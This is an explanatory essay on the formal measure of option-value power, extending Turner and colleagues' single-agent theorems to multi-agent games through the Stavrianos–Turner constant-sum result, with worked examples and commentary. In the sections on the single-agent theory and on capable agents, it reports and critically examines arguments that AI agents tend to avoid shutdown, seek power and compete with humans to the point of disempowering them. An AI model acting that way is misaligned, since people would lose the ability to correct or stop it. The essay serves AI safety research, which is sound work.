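# Option-value power among several agents, and whether its total is fixed

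## Two ideas of power and the question of a fixed total

The word "power" has two common meanings in political theory and in the study of artificial agents. The first is an agent's ability to bring about whatever it might turn out to want. The second is an agent's advantage over its rivals. A farmer who learns to irrigate her land gains power in the first sense, but she gains it in the second only if her neighbours do not learn to irrigate too.

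*Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) finds both meanings in Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined a person's power as the "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", which doesn't mention anyone else. In *Elements of Law*, he wrote that power is "no more, but the excess of the power of one above that of another". Read thinks Hobbes deliberately kept conflict out of the definition, then described how power works where good things are scarce and nobody can enforce a law. Realists in international relations, who study states as rivals with no government above them, start from the rival-relative meaning. Read quotes the realist Robert Gilpin: "one state's gain of power is by necessity another's loss".

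Option-value power is a mathematical version of the ability meaning. It is the best expected reward an agent could obtain, averaged over a range of goals the agent might have (the papers that use it write it POWER). The definition does not involve other agents. When several such agents share a world, it is an open question whether their total power, the sum of every agent's option-value power in one situation, is fixed or can grow and shrink. If it is fixed, one agent can gain only what others lose.

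### Power as average attainable reward

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) develops the single-agent theory to identify which actions are best for most goals. It uses a Markov decision process, which models one agent moving through a finite set of states. A state is a full description of the situation, such as the agent's position in a maze. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to the next state, perhaps with some element of chance. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning a number to every state. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. Rewards beyond the next step hardly matter when γ is near 0, but even distant rewards count almost as much as present ones when γ is near 1.

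For a single goal R, let V\*(s, γ) stand for the largest discounted sum of rewards that the agent could collect from state s if it acted perfectly. That measures how well placed the agent is for that one goal. Turner and colleagues then take a probability distribution D over reward functions and average:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

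E is the average over goals R drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it already occupies. The weights on future steps, γ, γ² and so on, add up to γ/(1−γ). The fraction in front divides by that sum, which turns the total into an average reward per step that stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a separate random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, where the reward averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will pick the better one for each goal, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. With n such states, the chance that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, so the largest averages n/(n+1). Three end states give 3/4 and nine give 9/10. The second option adds 1/6 to the agent's power, while the hundredth adds about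 one ten-thousandth.

An option is worth less if the agent cannot keep it. In one example from the paper, the agent may stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state, but from there its only move is back. Its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0 and falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because even when the neighbouring state is better, the agent can be there only every other step.

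All of these values depend on D. If D puts all its weight on the goal of being switched off, then the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues get round this by considering every version of a distribution that swaps which states carry which rewards. If one state offers all the options of another (up to relabelling) and perhaps more, then at least as many of these versions give the first state more power as give the second more. In that sense most goals favour keeping options open, and since an off state offers a single option, most goals favour staying on.

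### What the single-agent theorems leave open

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions people draw from it. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with a great many goals from the claim that a great many agents would pursue it, which he calls Goal Pursuit. Arguments about AI catastrophe depend on a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money, for example, would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he does not intend to rob a bank to get it.

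Thorstad has three objections to using the theorems as support for the catastrophic version. First, the results are about avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly once an agent is already bent on disempowering people, and they give no reason to think it would be. Second, a change in the environment can undo the result. Thorstad replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most goals now favour going to Dreamland. Third, we can learn little about the goals a trained agent will actually have by counting shuffled goals, just as it isn't mere luck that someone who helps an old lady across the street lacks the swapped preference for robbing her.

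Dreamland seems to me too easy a fix for real systems, but it shows that the measure n/(n+1) counts two states as two options no matter how similar they are.

Splitting one state into several near-copies raises an agent's measured power without giving it anything new to do. The two sides of the larger dispute disagree less than they seem to, since Turner and colleagues also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

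From 2022 on, Turner went further, arguing that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained agent need not want reward or anything the reward function describes. He now calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. The definition still works if R stands for a goal the agent has, however the agent acquired it, but then a distribution over reward functions does not predict what trained systems will want.

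Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. He proves that no complete ranking of situations by power ensures that an agent with unknown goals is likelier to choose the more powerful of any two. His proof for three outcomes compares two situations. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and face even odds between the other two. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects 1 in the first situation and 4/5 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/2 in the first and 3/5 in the second. Which situation gives more power therefore depends on which sort of agent is more common.

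Option-value power does rank striking out above raising in this case, with scores of 0.625 and 0.6 when rewards are uniformly distributed. But this ranking depends on the choice of a uniform distribution, and any sum of several agents' power also depends on the distribution chosen.

### From one agent to several

The single-agent theory treats everyone else as part of the environment, but the worry behind it was always about rivals. In 2020 Turner conjectured that the best policies for goals out of line with ours tend to be catastrophic for us, because those policies gain power. He called this the Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture, and used "catastrophe" to mean an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want.

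His illustration has two agents, Ogre and Giant, who each want power for themselves. Their reward functions are identical, but they still compete, like two people who each want to drink all the coffee. They cannot both have as much power as possible. If they did, Giant would guard its power by keeping Ogre away from the resources that most of the goals Ogre might have require. Ogre could then do better by dethroning Giant, so Ogre's power would not be at its maximum.

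The argument rules out only one case, in which both agents have maximum power and most goals draw on the same resources. The claim that total power is fixed is much stronger. Ogre and Giant might both grow for a long time before they meet, and Turner allowed that conflict between power-seekers might not come for a while. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but added that they did not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking disempowers others.

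By contrast, Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza whose members are so deferential that they would go along with any topping anyone proposed. Each member can bring about any outcome, so all of them have absolute power at the same time. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer, but he leaves the formal question open. The pizza group differs from Ogre and Giant in how the others would behave, so a definition of power for several agents has to specify that behaviour.

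Stavrianos worked on such a definition in 2021 with Turner as his mentor. Turner recalls that he first thought of measuring what an agent could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but that this did not seem quite right. They settled on treating the other players' strategies as the counterpart of the state. A more recent proposal, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), measures a person's power by the effective number of goals she can attain, and averages other people's behaviour over the goals they might have.

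The definition uses some standard game theory. For example, two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each can keep left or right. A strategy profile specifies how every player acts, given that player's goal; "both keep left" is one. A best response is the strategy that does best against what the others are doing, so if one driver keeps left, the other's best response is to keep left too. In a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are both equilibria.

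In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number in every outcome. The drivers' game is not constant-sum, since a crash is bad for both. Chess is constant-sum if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and Stavrianos counts draws as wins for black.

In a Bayesian game, each player has a private goal, called a type, and knows only how likely the other players' types are. For example, one colleague on a joint project may want it finished fast and another may want it polished, and neither knows what the other wants. A strategy must name an action for each type the player might have, and players judge an action by its expected reward over the others' possible types.

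A player's option-value power under a given strategy profile is the best expected reward the player could get while everyone else sticks to the profile, averaged over the player's own types. If two beginners both play chess badly, either could win by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves, so each has power 1. Their total power is therefore 2, even though their rewards in any game add up to 0.

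### Four claims under one name

Someone who calls power zero-sum may have any of four claims in mind.

1. Shares add to one. An actor's power share is its capabilities divided by everyone's. If two states have 30 and 10 units, their shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and shares will sum to one whatever happens in the world. This is arithmetic.
2. Total power is the same at every equilibrium of a given game. Stavrianos proved this for constant-sum games, and away from equilibrium the total is higher, as with the two beginners.
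3. When the situation changes, one agent's gain equals the others' loss. If two agents move from powers of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3, the claim holds; if they move to 0.7 and 0.4, it fails.
4. Agents' power is negatively correlated. Where one agent has more, the other tends to have less, but the total may vary. Powers of 0.9 and 0.3 in one situation, 0.6 and 0.4 in another and 0.5 and 0.8 in a third fit this description, with totals of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.3.

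Gilpin's sentence about states is a claim about gains and losses. Read uses "zero-sum" in the same sense, and calls power variable-sum if agents can gain together or lose together. A fixed total at equilibrium does not imply that gains and losses balance, because the change that makes one agent stronger may also change the game, by adding resources or altering what the players want, and the new game can have a different total. Even when gains and losses balance exactly, a given pair of agents need not be opposed, since two of three agents can gain together at the third's expense.

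Stavrianos makes claims of different strength. His theorem concerns a fixed total, while the general principle he draws from it, "power-scarcity", is that one player's gain tends to come at another's expense, which is closer to a correlation. The follow-up project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, describes a more general relationship between scarcity and how far the players' interests agree, with constant-sum games at one end and games where all players receive the same payoff at the other. It offers that relationship as an interpretation of these two extreme cases. If power means the capacity to realize an intention, everyone's power can in principle rise at once, as *Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988) argued long before this formal work.

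### Positional power

Two tests capture the power that realists attribute to states better than a sum does. An agent's positional power should fall when a rival's means grow and the agent's own do not, and it should stay the same when everyone's means grow in the same proportion. Power shares pass both tests. If two states have 30 and 10 units of capability, the weaker state's share is 1/4. That share drops to 1/7 if only the stronger state doubles its capabilities, and returns to 1/4 once the weaker state has doubled its own.

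A fixed total is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. Hobbes's "excess" shows that it is not sufficient. If power is one's own means minus the rival's, the two agents' powers always sum to zero. Agents with 3 and 2 units, for example, have powers of 1 and −1. But doubling everyone's means changes the powers to 2 and −2, so the measure fails the test of proportional growth. The ratio of one's own means to the rival's shows that a fixed total is not necessary. It passes both tests, yet the two agents' ratios add up to 2 when their means are equal and to 2.5 when one has twice the other's.

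Option-value power can fail both tests. If two agents are in separate rooms, each with two end states to choose from and no way to affect the other, each has power 2/3. If one room gains two more end states, the agent in it rises to 4/5 and the other stays at 2/3. If both rooms gain two, both agents rise to 4/5. Any positional character must therefore come from how the agents' choices affect one another and how each agent responds.

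## The proof that total power is fixed when interests are strictly opposed

Option-value power is most likely to resemble the power of states when agents' interests are strictly opposed, since any reward one agent gains is lost by the others. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, writing under their forum names midco and TurnTrout, prove that total power is fixed at equilibrium in such games.

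### A player's power in a Bayesian game

Stavrianos introduces the definition with a team project. A member of the team does best if her colleagues follow her orders and worst if they sabotage her, but usually they have goals of their own that partly agree with hers.

In the formal version, a Bayesian game, every player i has a type tᵢ drawn from a joint distribution that all the players know, and everyone chooses an action at the same time. If a is the full list of actions, player i receives the reward rᵢ(tᵢ, a). A strategy σᵢ states, for each type, how likely the player is to pick each action, and σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i. The value of an action to a player of a given type is

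$$f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})=\mathbb{E}\left[r_i(t_i,a)\right]$$

The average runs over the types the others might have, given tᵢ, and over the actions they might then pick. The player's power is the value of the best action, averaged over the player's own types:

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Suppose the team member is equally likely to want speed or polish. Given what her colleagues do, her best action would earn her 0.9 if she wants speed and 0.5 if she wants polish, so her power is the average, 0.7.

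Her own strategy does not appear in this formula because the maximum assumes that she acts perfectly. She therefore cannot gain power by getting better at her job.

The formula also assumes that she knows the others' strategies. Adam Shimi, a researcher who commented on the post, objected that this hides the hard problem of finding out what the other players will do. Two language models played worse without this knowledge in *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which used newly generated two-player card games with betting. For five of the games, the researchers calculated the best response to a fixed, programmed opponent and scored play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored about 1 when it could read the opponent's program and 0.81 when it could not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from about 1 to 0.71. A player's option-value power is the same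 in both conditions, but the player can use all of it only when it can read the opponent's program.

The definition also excludes threats and commitments, because it holds the others' strategies fixed while the player looks for her best action. Turner's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who convincingly tears off her steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Turner considers this a real kind of power over other reasoners but leaves it out of scope.

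### The theorem and its proof

A Bayesian game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same number c for every combination of types and actions. The theorem states that in such a game total power is at least c under every strategy profile σ, with equality exactly when σ is an equilibrium. The proof is a chain of four steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) &= \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]\\
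&\ge \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\sigma_i(t_i)}\left[f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]\\
&= \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t)}\left[r_i(t_i,a)\right]\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t)}\left[\sum_i r_i(t_i,a)\right]=c
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition. The second replaces each player's best action with the mix of actions the player uses, which can't be worth more than the best action. In the third line, f already averages over the other players' types and actions, so averaging over the player's own as well gives the expected reward. The fourth line sums the rewards before averaging instead of after, which doesn't change the result, and the sum inside the brackets is always c.

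Only the second line contains an inequality. It becomes an equality for player i if, for every type that could occur, that player picks only actions that are best against what the others do. The shortfalls are never negative, so they cannot cancel across players, and the totals match only if every player is best responding, which is the definition of an equilibrium. The argument works for any number of players.

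Stavrianos explains the result as double counting. When a player makes a mistake, that player had the power to avoid it and the opponents had the power to profit from it, so the same reward is counted in both the player's power and the opponents' power.

### Matching pennies

The simplest example is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins otherwise. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, so c is 1.

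Each player's power depends only on how predictable the other is. If the mismatcher shows heads 80% of the time, the matcher can win 80% of games by always showing heads. Against an opponent who shows heads and tails equally often, neither player can win more than half the time. The table gives total power for four strategy profiles.

| Matcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows heads | Matcher's power | Mismatcher's power | Total power |
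|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If p and q are the probabilities with which the two players show heads, the total is 1 + |p − ½| + |q − ½|. It reaches its minimum of 1 only at p = q = ½, which is the game's only equilibrium.

In the last row, the matcher wins every game, yet both players have as much power as the rules allow. The mismatcher could win by turning her coin over, and option-value power measures what she could do, even if she never does it.

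### Power as reward plus regret

The double counting can be made exact. *ApproxED*, a paper on computing equilibria, supplies the term needed. *ApproxED* (2023) defines a player's regret as the most that the player could gain by changing only their own strategy. A player's best attainable reward is therefore the reward they actually expect plus their regret. If we average over types and add up the players, we get

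$$\text{total power}=\text{total expected reward}+\text{total regret}$$

Neither Stavrianos nor Turner states this identity, but it follows from their definition alone, and it holds in every game, whether or not the rewards have a constant sum. In the second row of the table, the expected rewards add up to 1. The matcher wins half the time and could win 80% of the time, so his regret is 0.3. The mismatcher has no regret, so total power is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3.

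At equilibrium no player has any regret, so each player's power equals their expected reward. The equality in the theorem is then just the assumption that rewards sum to c. Without that assumption, equilibrium does not fix total power. If the two drivers on the narrow road each get 1 for passing safely and 0 for crashing, it is an equilibrium for both to keep left, with total power 2, and also for both to choose a side by tossing a coin, with total power 1.

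Game researchers have measured the other part of the identity for years under different names. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for training programs on games, calls the sum of all players' regrets NashConv and treats it as a common measure of how close an algorithm has come to equilibrium. For two-player constant-sum games, the library also measures exploitability, which is half of NashConv, so total power in such a game is c plus twice the exploitability. Researchers can therefore use existing results to calculate how total power changes as programs improve.

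With two players, each player's own power is fixed at equilibrium, as well as the total. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) restates, implies that each player's expected reward is the same at every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. The same holds for any constant sum. With three players, individual power can differ between equilibria. Suppose that one player must award a prize of 1 to either of two others and gets nothing either way. Any choice is an equilibrium and total power is always 1, but a contender's power may be 1 or 0, depending on whom the chooser picks.

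### Repeated play

In the theorem each player acts once, whereas in the single-agent theory an agent moves from state to state. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend their definition to stochastic games, in which the players' actions also determine the next state, and Turner expected the extension to come naturally. The extension takes only a few lines for two players with strictly opposed rewards.

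Suppose every state s gives the two players rewards R₁(s) and R₂(s), which always add up to c. Let Vᵢ(s) be the discounted sum of rewards that player i expects from state s onwards when both follow the profile σ. Whatever the players do, their discounted rewards add up to c now, γc at the next step, γ²c after that, and so on. So V₁(s) + V₂(s) = c/(1−γ) in every state.

Now let σ be an equilibrium from every state, meaning that neither player could do better from anywhere by changing only their own strategy. Then Vᵢ(s) is also the best that player i could achieve against the other's strategy, and it can take the place of V* in the single-agent formula. Adding the two players' powers gives

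$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left[\frac{c}{1-\gamma}-c\right]=c$$

Without the fraction in front, the total would be γc/(1−γ), which is still the same in every state but grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose two players start in a state that pays each 1/2 and play matching pennies once. Both then stay forever in a state that pays the winner 1 and the loser 0 at each step. At the start, each player has power 1/2. After the game, the winner has power 1 and the loser has none.

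As long as the two players stay in equilibrium, any event inside the game that raises one player's power lowers the other's by the same amount. This is the closest the theorem comes to Gilpin's claim that one state's gain is another's loss. The theorem does not cover changes to the game itself, such as a discovery that doubles every reward.

### The assumption about goals

Option-value power is supposed to average over many goals, but the theorem's central assumption leaves each player with only one. This follows directly from Stavrianos's definition of a constant-sum game, though he does not mention it.

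The rewards must add up to c for every combination of types. If we fix everyone's actions and change only one player's type, the other players' rewards stay the same, because they depend only on their own types and the actions. That player's reward is c minus the rest, so it stays the same too. This holds for every combination of actions, so all of a player's types describe the same goal, and the average over goals is an average over copies of that goal. A player can still learn something from their type about how the others are likely to act, but the type can't change what the player wants.

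The theorem does not cover games in which the players' goals are independent. In matching pennies, for example, suppose each player is equally likely to want the coins to match or to differ, independently of the other. When both want a match, they win or lose together, so their rewards add up to 2 or 0 instead of a constant.

We can keep a range of possible goals for each player if we require the rewards to add up to c only for combinations of types that can occur, and correlate the types so that the goals always oppose each other. For example, a single coin toss might decide whether Ann wants a match and Bob a mismatch, or the other way round. Each of them then has two possible goals, and the proof still works because its last two lines average only over combinations that occur. Turner seems to have had something like this in mind, since he wrote in the comments of players whose types come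 from "the constant-sum distribution". But if Ann knows her own goal, she also knows Bob's. With three or more players, a player who knows her own goal knows only what the others' rewards add up to.

This is much stronger than saying that two agents often get in each other's way, and stronger than saying that they depend on the same limited supplies. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* warns against confusing limited supplies with strictly opposed interests. Payoffs in a game measure how much the players value an outcome, so their sum can change even when resources only move from one player to another. If a thief takes a week's rent from a poor family and hardly notices the money, the total amount of money is unchanged but the sum of the payoffs has fallen.

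The number c also depends on the units of reward. If we double the matcher's rewards in matching pennies, the players' incentives don't change, but the rewards now add up to 2 when the matcher wins and to 1 when he loses. Total power at equilibrium becomes 1.5. In repeated play, this rescaling would give states that favour the matcher a higher total than other states. The single-agent theory can ignore this problem because it only compares one agent's power in different situations. To add the power of two agents, we first have to decide how much a unit of one agent's reward is worth in units of the other's.

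### Objections to the theorem

Shimi raised the first objection, telling midco and TurnTrout that the work was correct but amounted to the obvious point that, in a game where not everyone can win, better play by one side leaves the others less able to get what they want. He thought a new definition with a single theorem needed a better argument for why anyone should care.

Turner answered that he hadn't found it obvious. He had expected that if the players' goals were opposed, total power would be constant no matter how they played. When Stavrianos proposed the theorem, Turner did not believe it at first. He was excited by being able to prove something about conflict between agents using a notion of power that mirrors the one in the single-agent results.

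This made Shimi reread the proof, and he found he had missed the same point. Turner's first guess was based on treating power as a player's chance of winning, and two players' chances add up to 1 whatever they do. The actual definition measures how well each player could do while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. This is worked out separately for each player, so the results need not be achievable together. Shimi became somewhat more interested after rereading the proof. I think his first reaction was still partly right, because the proof is very short once power is written as reward plus regret.

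Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, raised a different objection. He did not dispute that better play by one person is bad for the rest, but it bothered him that total power is highest when everybody plays badly. That sounds close to saying that everyone would be better off if everyone were incompetent, which cannot be true in a zero-sum game. He suggested using "useful power", defined as a player's share of total power. Under this definition, players could not all become more powerful by becoming less competent.

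Turner replied that this would be misleading, because it would force a varying total to be constant. He argued that total power falls when agents play better, because they leave less to exploit, and that contrary intuitions are wrong, but Kokotajlo was not persuaded.

The identity shows that total regret is exactly the part of power that no player ends up with. Kokotajlo wants a measure that tracks what the players end up with, while Turner wants a measure of what they could get. In matching pennies, shares of total power behave as Kokotajlo hoped, since each player has half of the total both at equilibrium and when both always show heads. But if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, both players have power 0 at equilibrium, and their shares are 0 divided by 0. Shares therefore can't serve as Kokotajlo's measure without a further rule for choosing the zero point of the payoffs.

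### Whether capable agents have less total power

Stavrianos uses the theorem to predict that power will become increasingly scarce as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. He links this to power-scarcity, his general principle that one player tends to gain at another's expense, and to Turner's Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture.

The forecast assumes that more capable agents play closer to equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't support that assumption. Stavrianos suggested in the comments that improving your actions has no effect on your own power and lowers your opponents'. The first claim is always true, but the second depends on what counts as an improvement. Total power falls when players become harder to exploit, which is a different skill from exploiting others. In the table above, a matcher who notices that his opponent favours heads, and switches from an even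 mix to always showing heads, raises his winning rate from 50% to 80%. But he also becomes completely predictable, so the mismatcher's power rises from 0.5 to 1, and total power rises from 1.3 to 1.8.

Players who keep learning need not settle down either. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied a large family of learning rules in which each player favours the actions that would have earned the most so far, with a penalty that keeps the player from abandoning the alternatives. In games such as matching pennies, where the equilibrium uses every action, these players circle the equilibrium without approaching it. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Total power must therefore keep returning to about its starting value, even though each player does almost as well over time as the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight.

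Go programs can be far stronger than any human and still be easy to exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the adversary does equally well with either colour, then two copies of that version playing each other have a total power of at least 1.94. For comparison, the total would be 1 for perfect players and 2 for hopeless beginners. KataGo's developer then trained the program on the positions that had defeated it. A new adversary still won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version searched very deeply before each move, so total power was at least 1.12. Both totals are lower limits because a better adversary may exist.

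The evidence from language models is mixed. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated equilibria for 27 of their zero-sum betting games. Five frontier models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Breaking even doesn't show that a model plays the equilibrium strategy, because someone who always shows heads also breaks even against an opponent who mixes evenly. The researchers therefore gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where equilibrium play is random. No model randomised in the right proportions, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. An opponent could exploit these mistakes to gain about 0.02 chips per deal from Astra and 0.13 from the weakest group. Counting only this kind of mistake, total power for two copies of the same model is about 0.04 chips for Astra and 0.26 for the weakest group, compared with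 zero at equilibrium. In these games, then, stronger models have less total power.

Simpler games give the opposite result. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on versions of matching pennies, one of which is constant-sum. When Qwen3.8 played the matcher in that version, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first in about 87% of its immediate answers at a base prize of $100. When it reasoned before answering, it chose the first-listed action in 1,432 of 1,440 replies across all prizes. An opponent who knew the order of the list could beat it almost every time, so reasoning raised the opponent's power. In the other versions, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 worked out the correct odds in every reply that Foster sampled, but then argued for picking one action anyway. Access to a random number generator helped, but four of the six models remained exploitable, partly because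 some of them often did not use it.

Among people, practice at high stakes seems to bring play closer to equilibrium. A tennis server wants to be unpredictable for the same reason as a player in matching pennies. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise Gender and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million serves and found that higher-ranked players conform more closely to the theory. With more than two players, however, even finding an equilibrium is hard. According to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), no fast general method is known for this problem or others in its class, and the methods that scale to large games are not guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

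Even where the forecast holds, power becomes scarce only because players make fewer mistakes for their opponents to exploit. If the mismatcher who favoured heads learns to mix evenly, the matcher's power falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and hers stays at 0.5, so he loses 0.3 and nobody gains it. In Turner's conjecture, agents leave each other alone until they grow enough to need the same resources, and then they come into conflict. A constant-sum game has no such peaceful stage, because the players' interests are as opposed when they are beginners as when they are experts.

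Stavrianos argued that if power-scarcity grows as goals diverge, even an AI whose goals were merely unrelated to ours would have a reason to compete with us for power. When a commenter called Pattern asked whether the principle holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos replied that he and Turner only conjectured it. Pattern doubted it because people in real life may invent new moves, such as futures contracts, that give everyone more options, whereas all the moves in a game exist from the start.

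## Worked games with independent goals and limited resources

The theorem requires strictly opposed goals, but most agents' goals are only partly opposed or are unrelated. The two games below were invented to test such cases, with numbers small enough to check by hand. In one, three voters share a single decision. In the other, two agents share a limited stock of sites, and the result depends on whether one can take the other's sites by force.

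### Three voters with independent wishes

Three voters decide on a bill. Each is equally likely to want it to pass or fail, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. A voter receives 1 if they get the outcome they want and 0 otherwise, so their option-value power is their chance of getting that outcome.

Under majority rule, a voter loses only when both other voters disagree with them, which happens a quarter of the time. So each voter has power 3/4, and total power is 2.25.

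If the bill needs all three votes, a voter who wants it to fail can always block it, while a voter who wants it to pass succeeds only if both others do too, which has a chance of 1/4. Each voter's power is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 5/8, so total power is 1.875. If one voter is a dictator, that voter has power 1, and the other two each have power 1/2 because the dictator happens to agree with them half the time. Total power is then 2.

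A vote for an outcome never makes that outcome less likely, so honest voting is an equilibrium under all three rules. The totals therefore differ because of the voting rule itself, whereas in matching pennies total power rose because players made mistakes. Switching from majority rule to unanimity lowers every voter's power by 1/8. Switching from majority rule to dictatorship raises one voter's power by 1/4 and lowers each other voter's power by 1/4.

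With these wishes, majority rule has the highest total of any voting rule because it always satisfies the larger side. All three voters agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise two are satisfied, so the average number of satisfied voters is 3 × 1/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 2.25.

### Influence and shares of a prize

Political scientists have argued about a similar total for decades. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the measurement of voting power to Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 started from r, a voter's chance of being on the winning side when everyone votes at random. In the three-voter game, r equals option-value power.

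Penrose saw that r mixes influence with luck. Under the voting rule that the six founding members of today's European Union used from 1958, for example, Luxembourg's one vote could never change the result, yet Luxembourg was on the successful side half the time. Penrose therefore measured voting power by ψ = 2r − 1, which is 0 for a voter who never matters and 1 for a dictator. It also equals the chance that a voter is decisive, meaning that the others have split so that this voter's choice settles the outcome. The lawyer John Banzhaf later reinvented the idea independently, and many writers now call ψ the Banzhaf measure.

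Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. They treated a vote as a game in which the winning side divides a fixed prize, and measured a voter's power by the share the voter can expect. The prize is set to 1, so the shares always add up to 1.

| Rule | Option-value power | Total | Chance of being decisive | Total | Shapley–Shubik index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
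| Majority | 3/4 each | 2.25 | 1/2 each | 1.5 | 1/3 each | 1 |
| Unanimity | 5/8 each | 1.875 | 1/4 each | 0.75 | 1/3 each | 1 |
| Dictator | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

In this game, an agent's option-value power is 1/2 plus half its chance of being decisive. The dictator's two subjects have no influence, but their combined power is 1 because option-value power includes what an agent gets by luck as well as what it can bring about.

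Felsenthal and Machover call the two ideas I-power, for influence, and P-power, for a share of a prize. Influence matters to people who care about which policy wins. A policy is a public good or harm that affects everyone, however they voted, and its total value isn't fixed. The prize is a private good that only the winners get, and it matters to people who mainly want to hold office. The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 that most votes decide what a group will do, and that such an action can't be divided and handed out. He allowed exceptions, such as a party convention where the winning candidate can reward the delegations that gave their support.

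In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) describe the long history of mistakenly treating influence as a fixed stock. Writers who used Banzhaf's work usually divided each voter's chance of being decisive by the sum of everyone's chances. The resulting shares add up to 1 by construction, so they can hide changes in influence. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, all ten existing members became less likely to be decisive in the Council of Ministers. But Ireland lost less than most of the others, so its share rose, which could be misread as a gain in power.

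Influence also differs from money in that pooling it can change the total. Under the 1958 rule, France and Germany each had a 5/16 chance of being decisive and Belgium had a 3/16 chance, for a total of 13/16. If the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc would have had a 3/4 chance of being decisive, slightly less than that total.

The strongest case for a fixed total of influence comes from Philip Straffin, who showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik index also measures influence if the voters' wishes are linked by a shared chance p of wanting the bill to pass, with p equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With three voters, a given voter is decisive under majority rule when the other two disagree, which has a chance of 2p(1 − p). Under unanimity, the voter is decisive when both others vote yes, which has a chance of p². Both expressions average 1/3 over all values of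 p, so the three voters' chances of being decisive add up to 1 under either rule.

Even in this model, total option-value power varies with the voting rule. The three voters now all agree half the time, so majority rule satisfies 2.5 of them on average, compared with 2.25 under unanimity. Felsenthal and Machover object that the model makes voters behave like clones, and so measures more than the voting rule.

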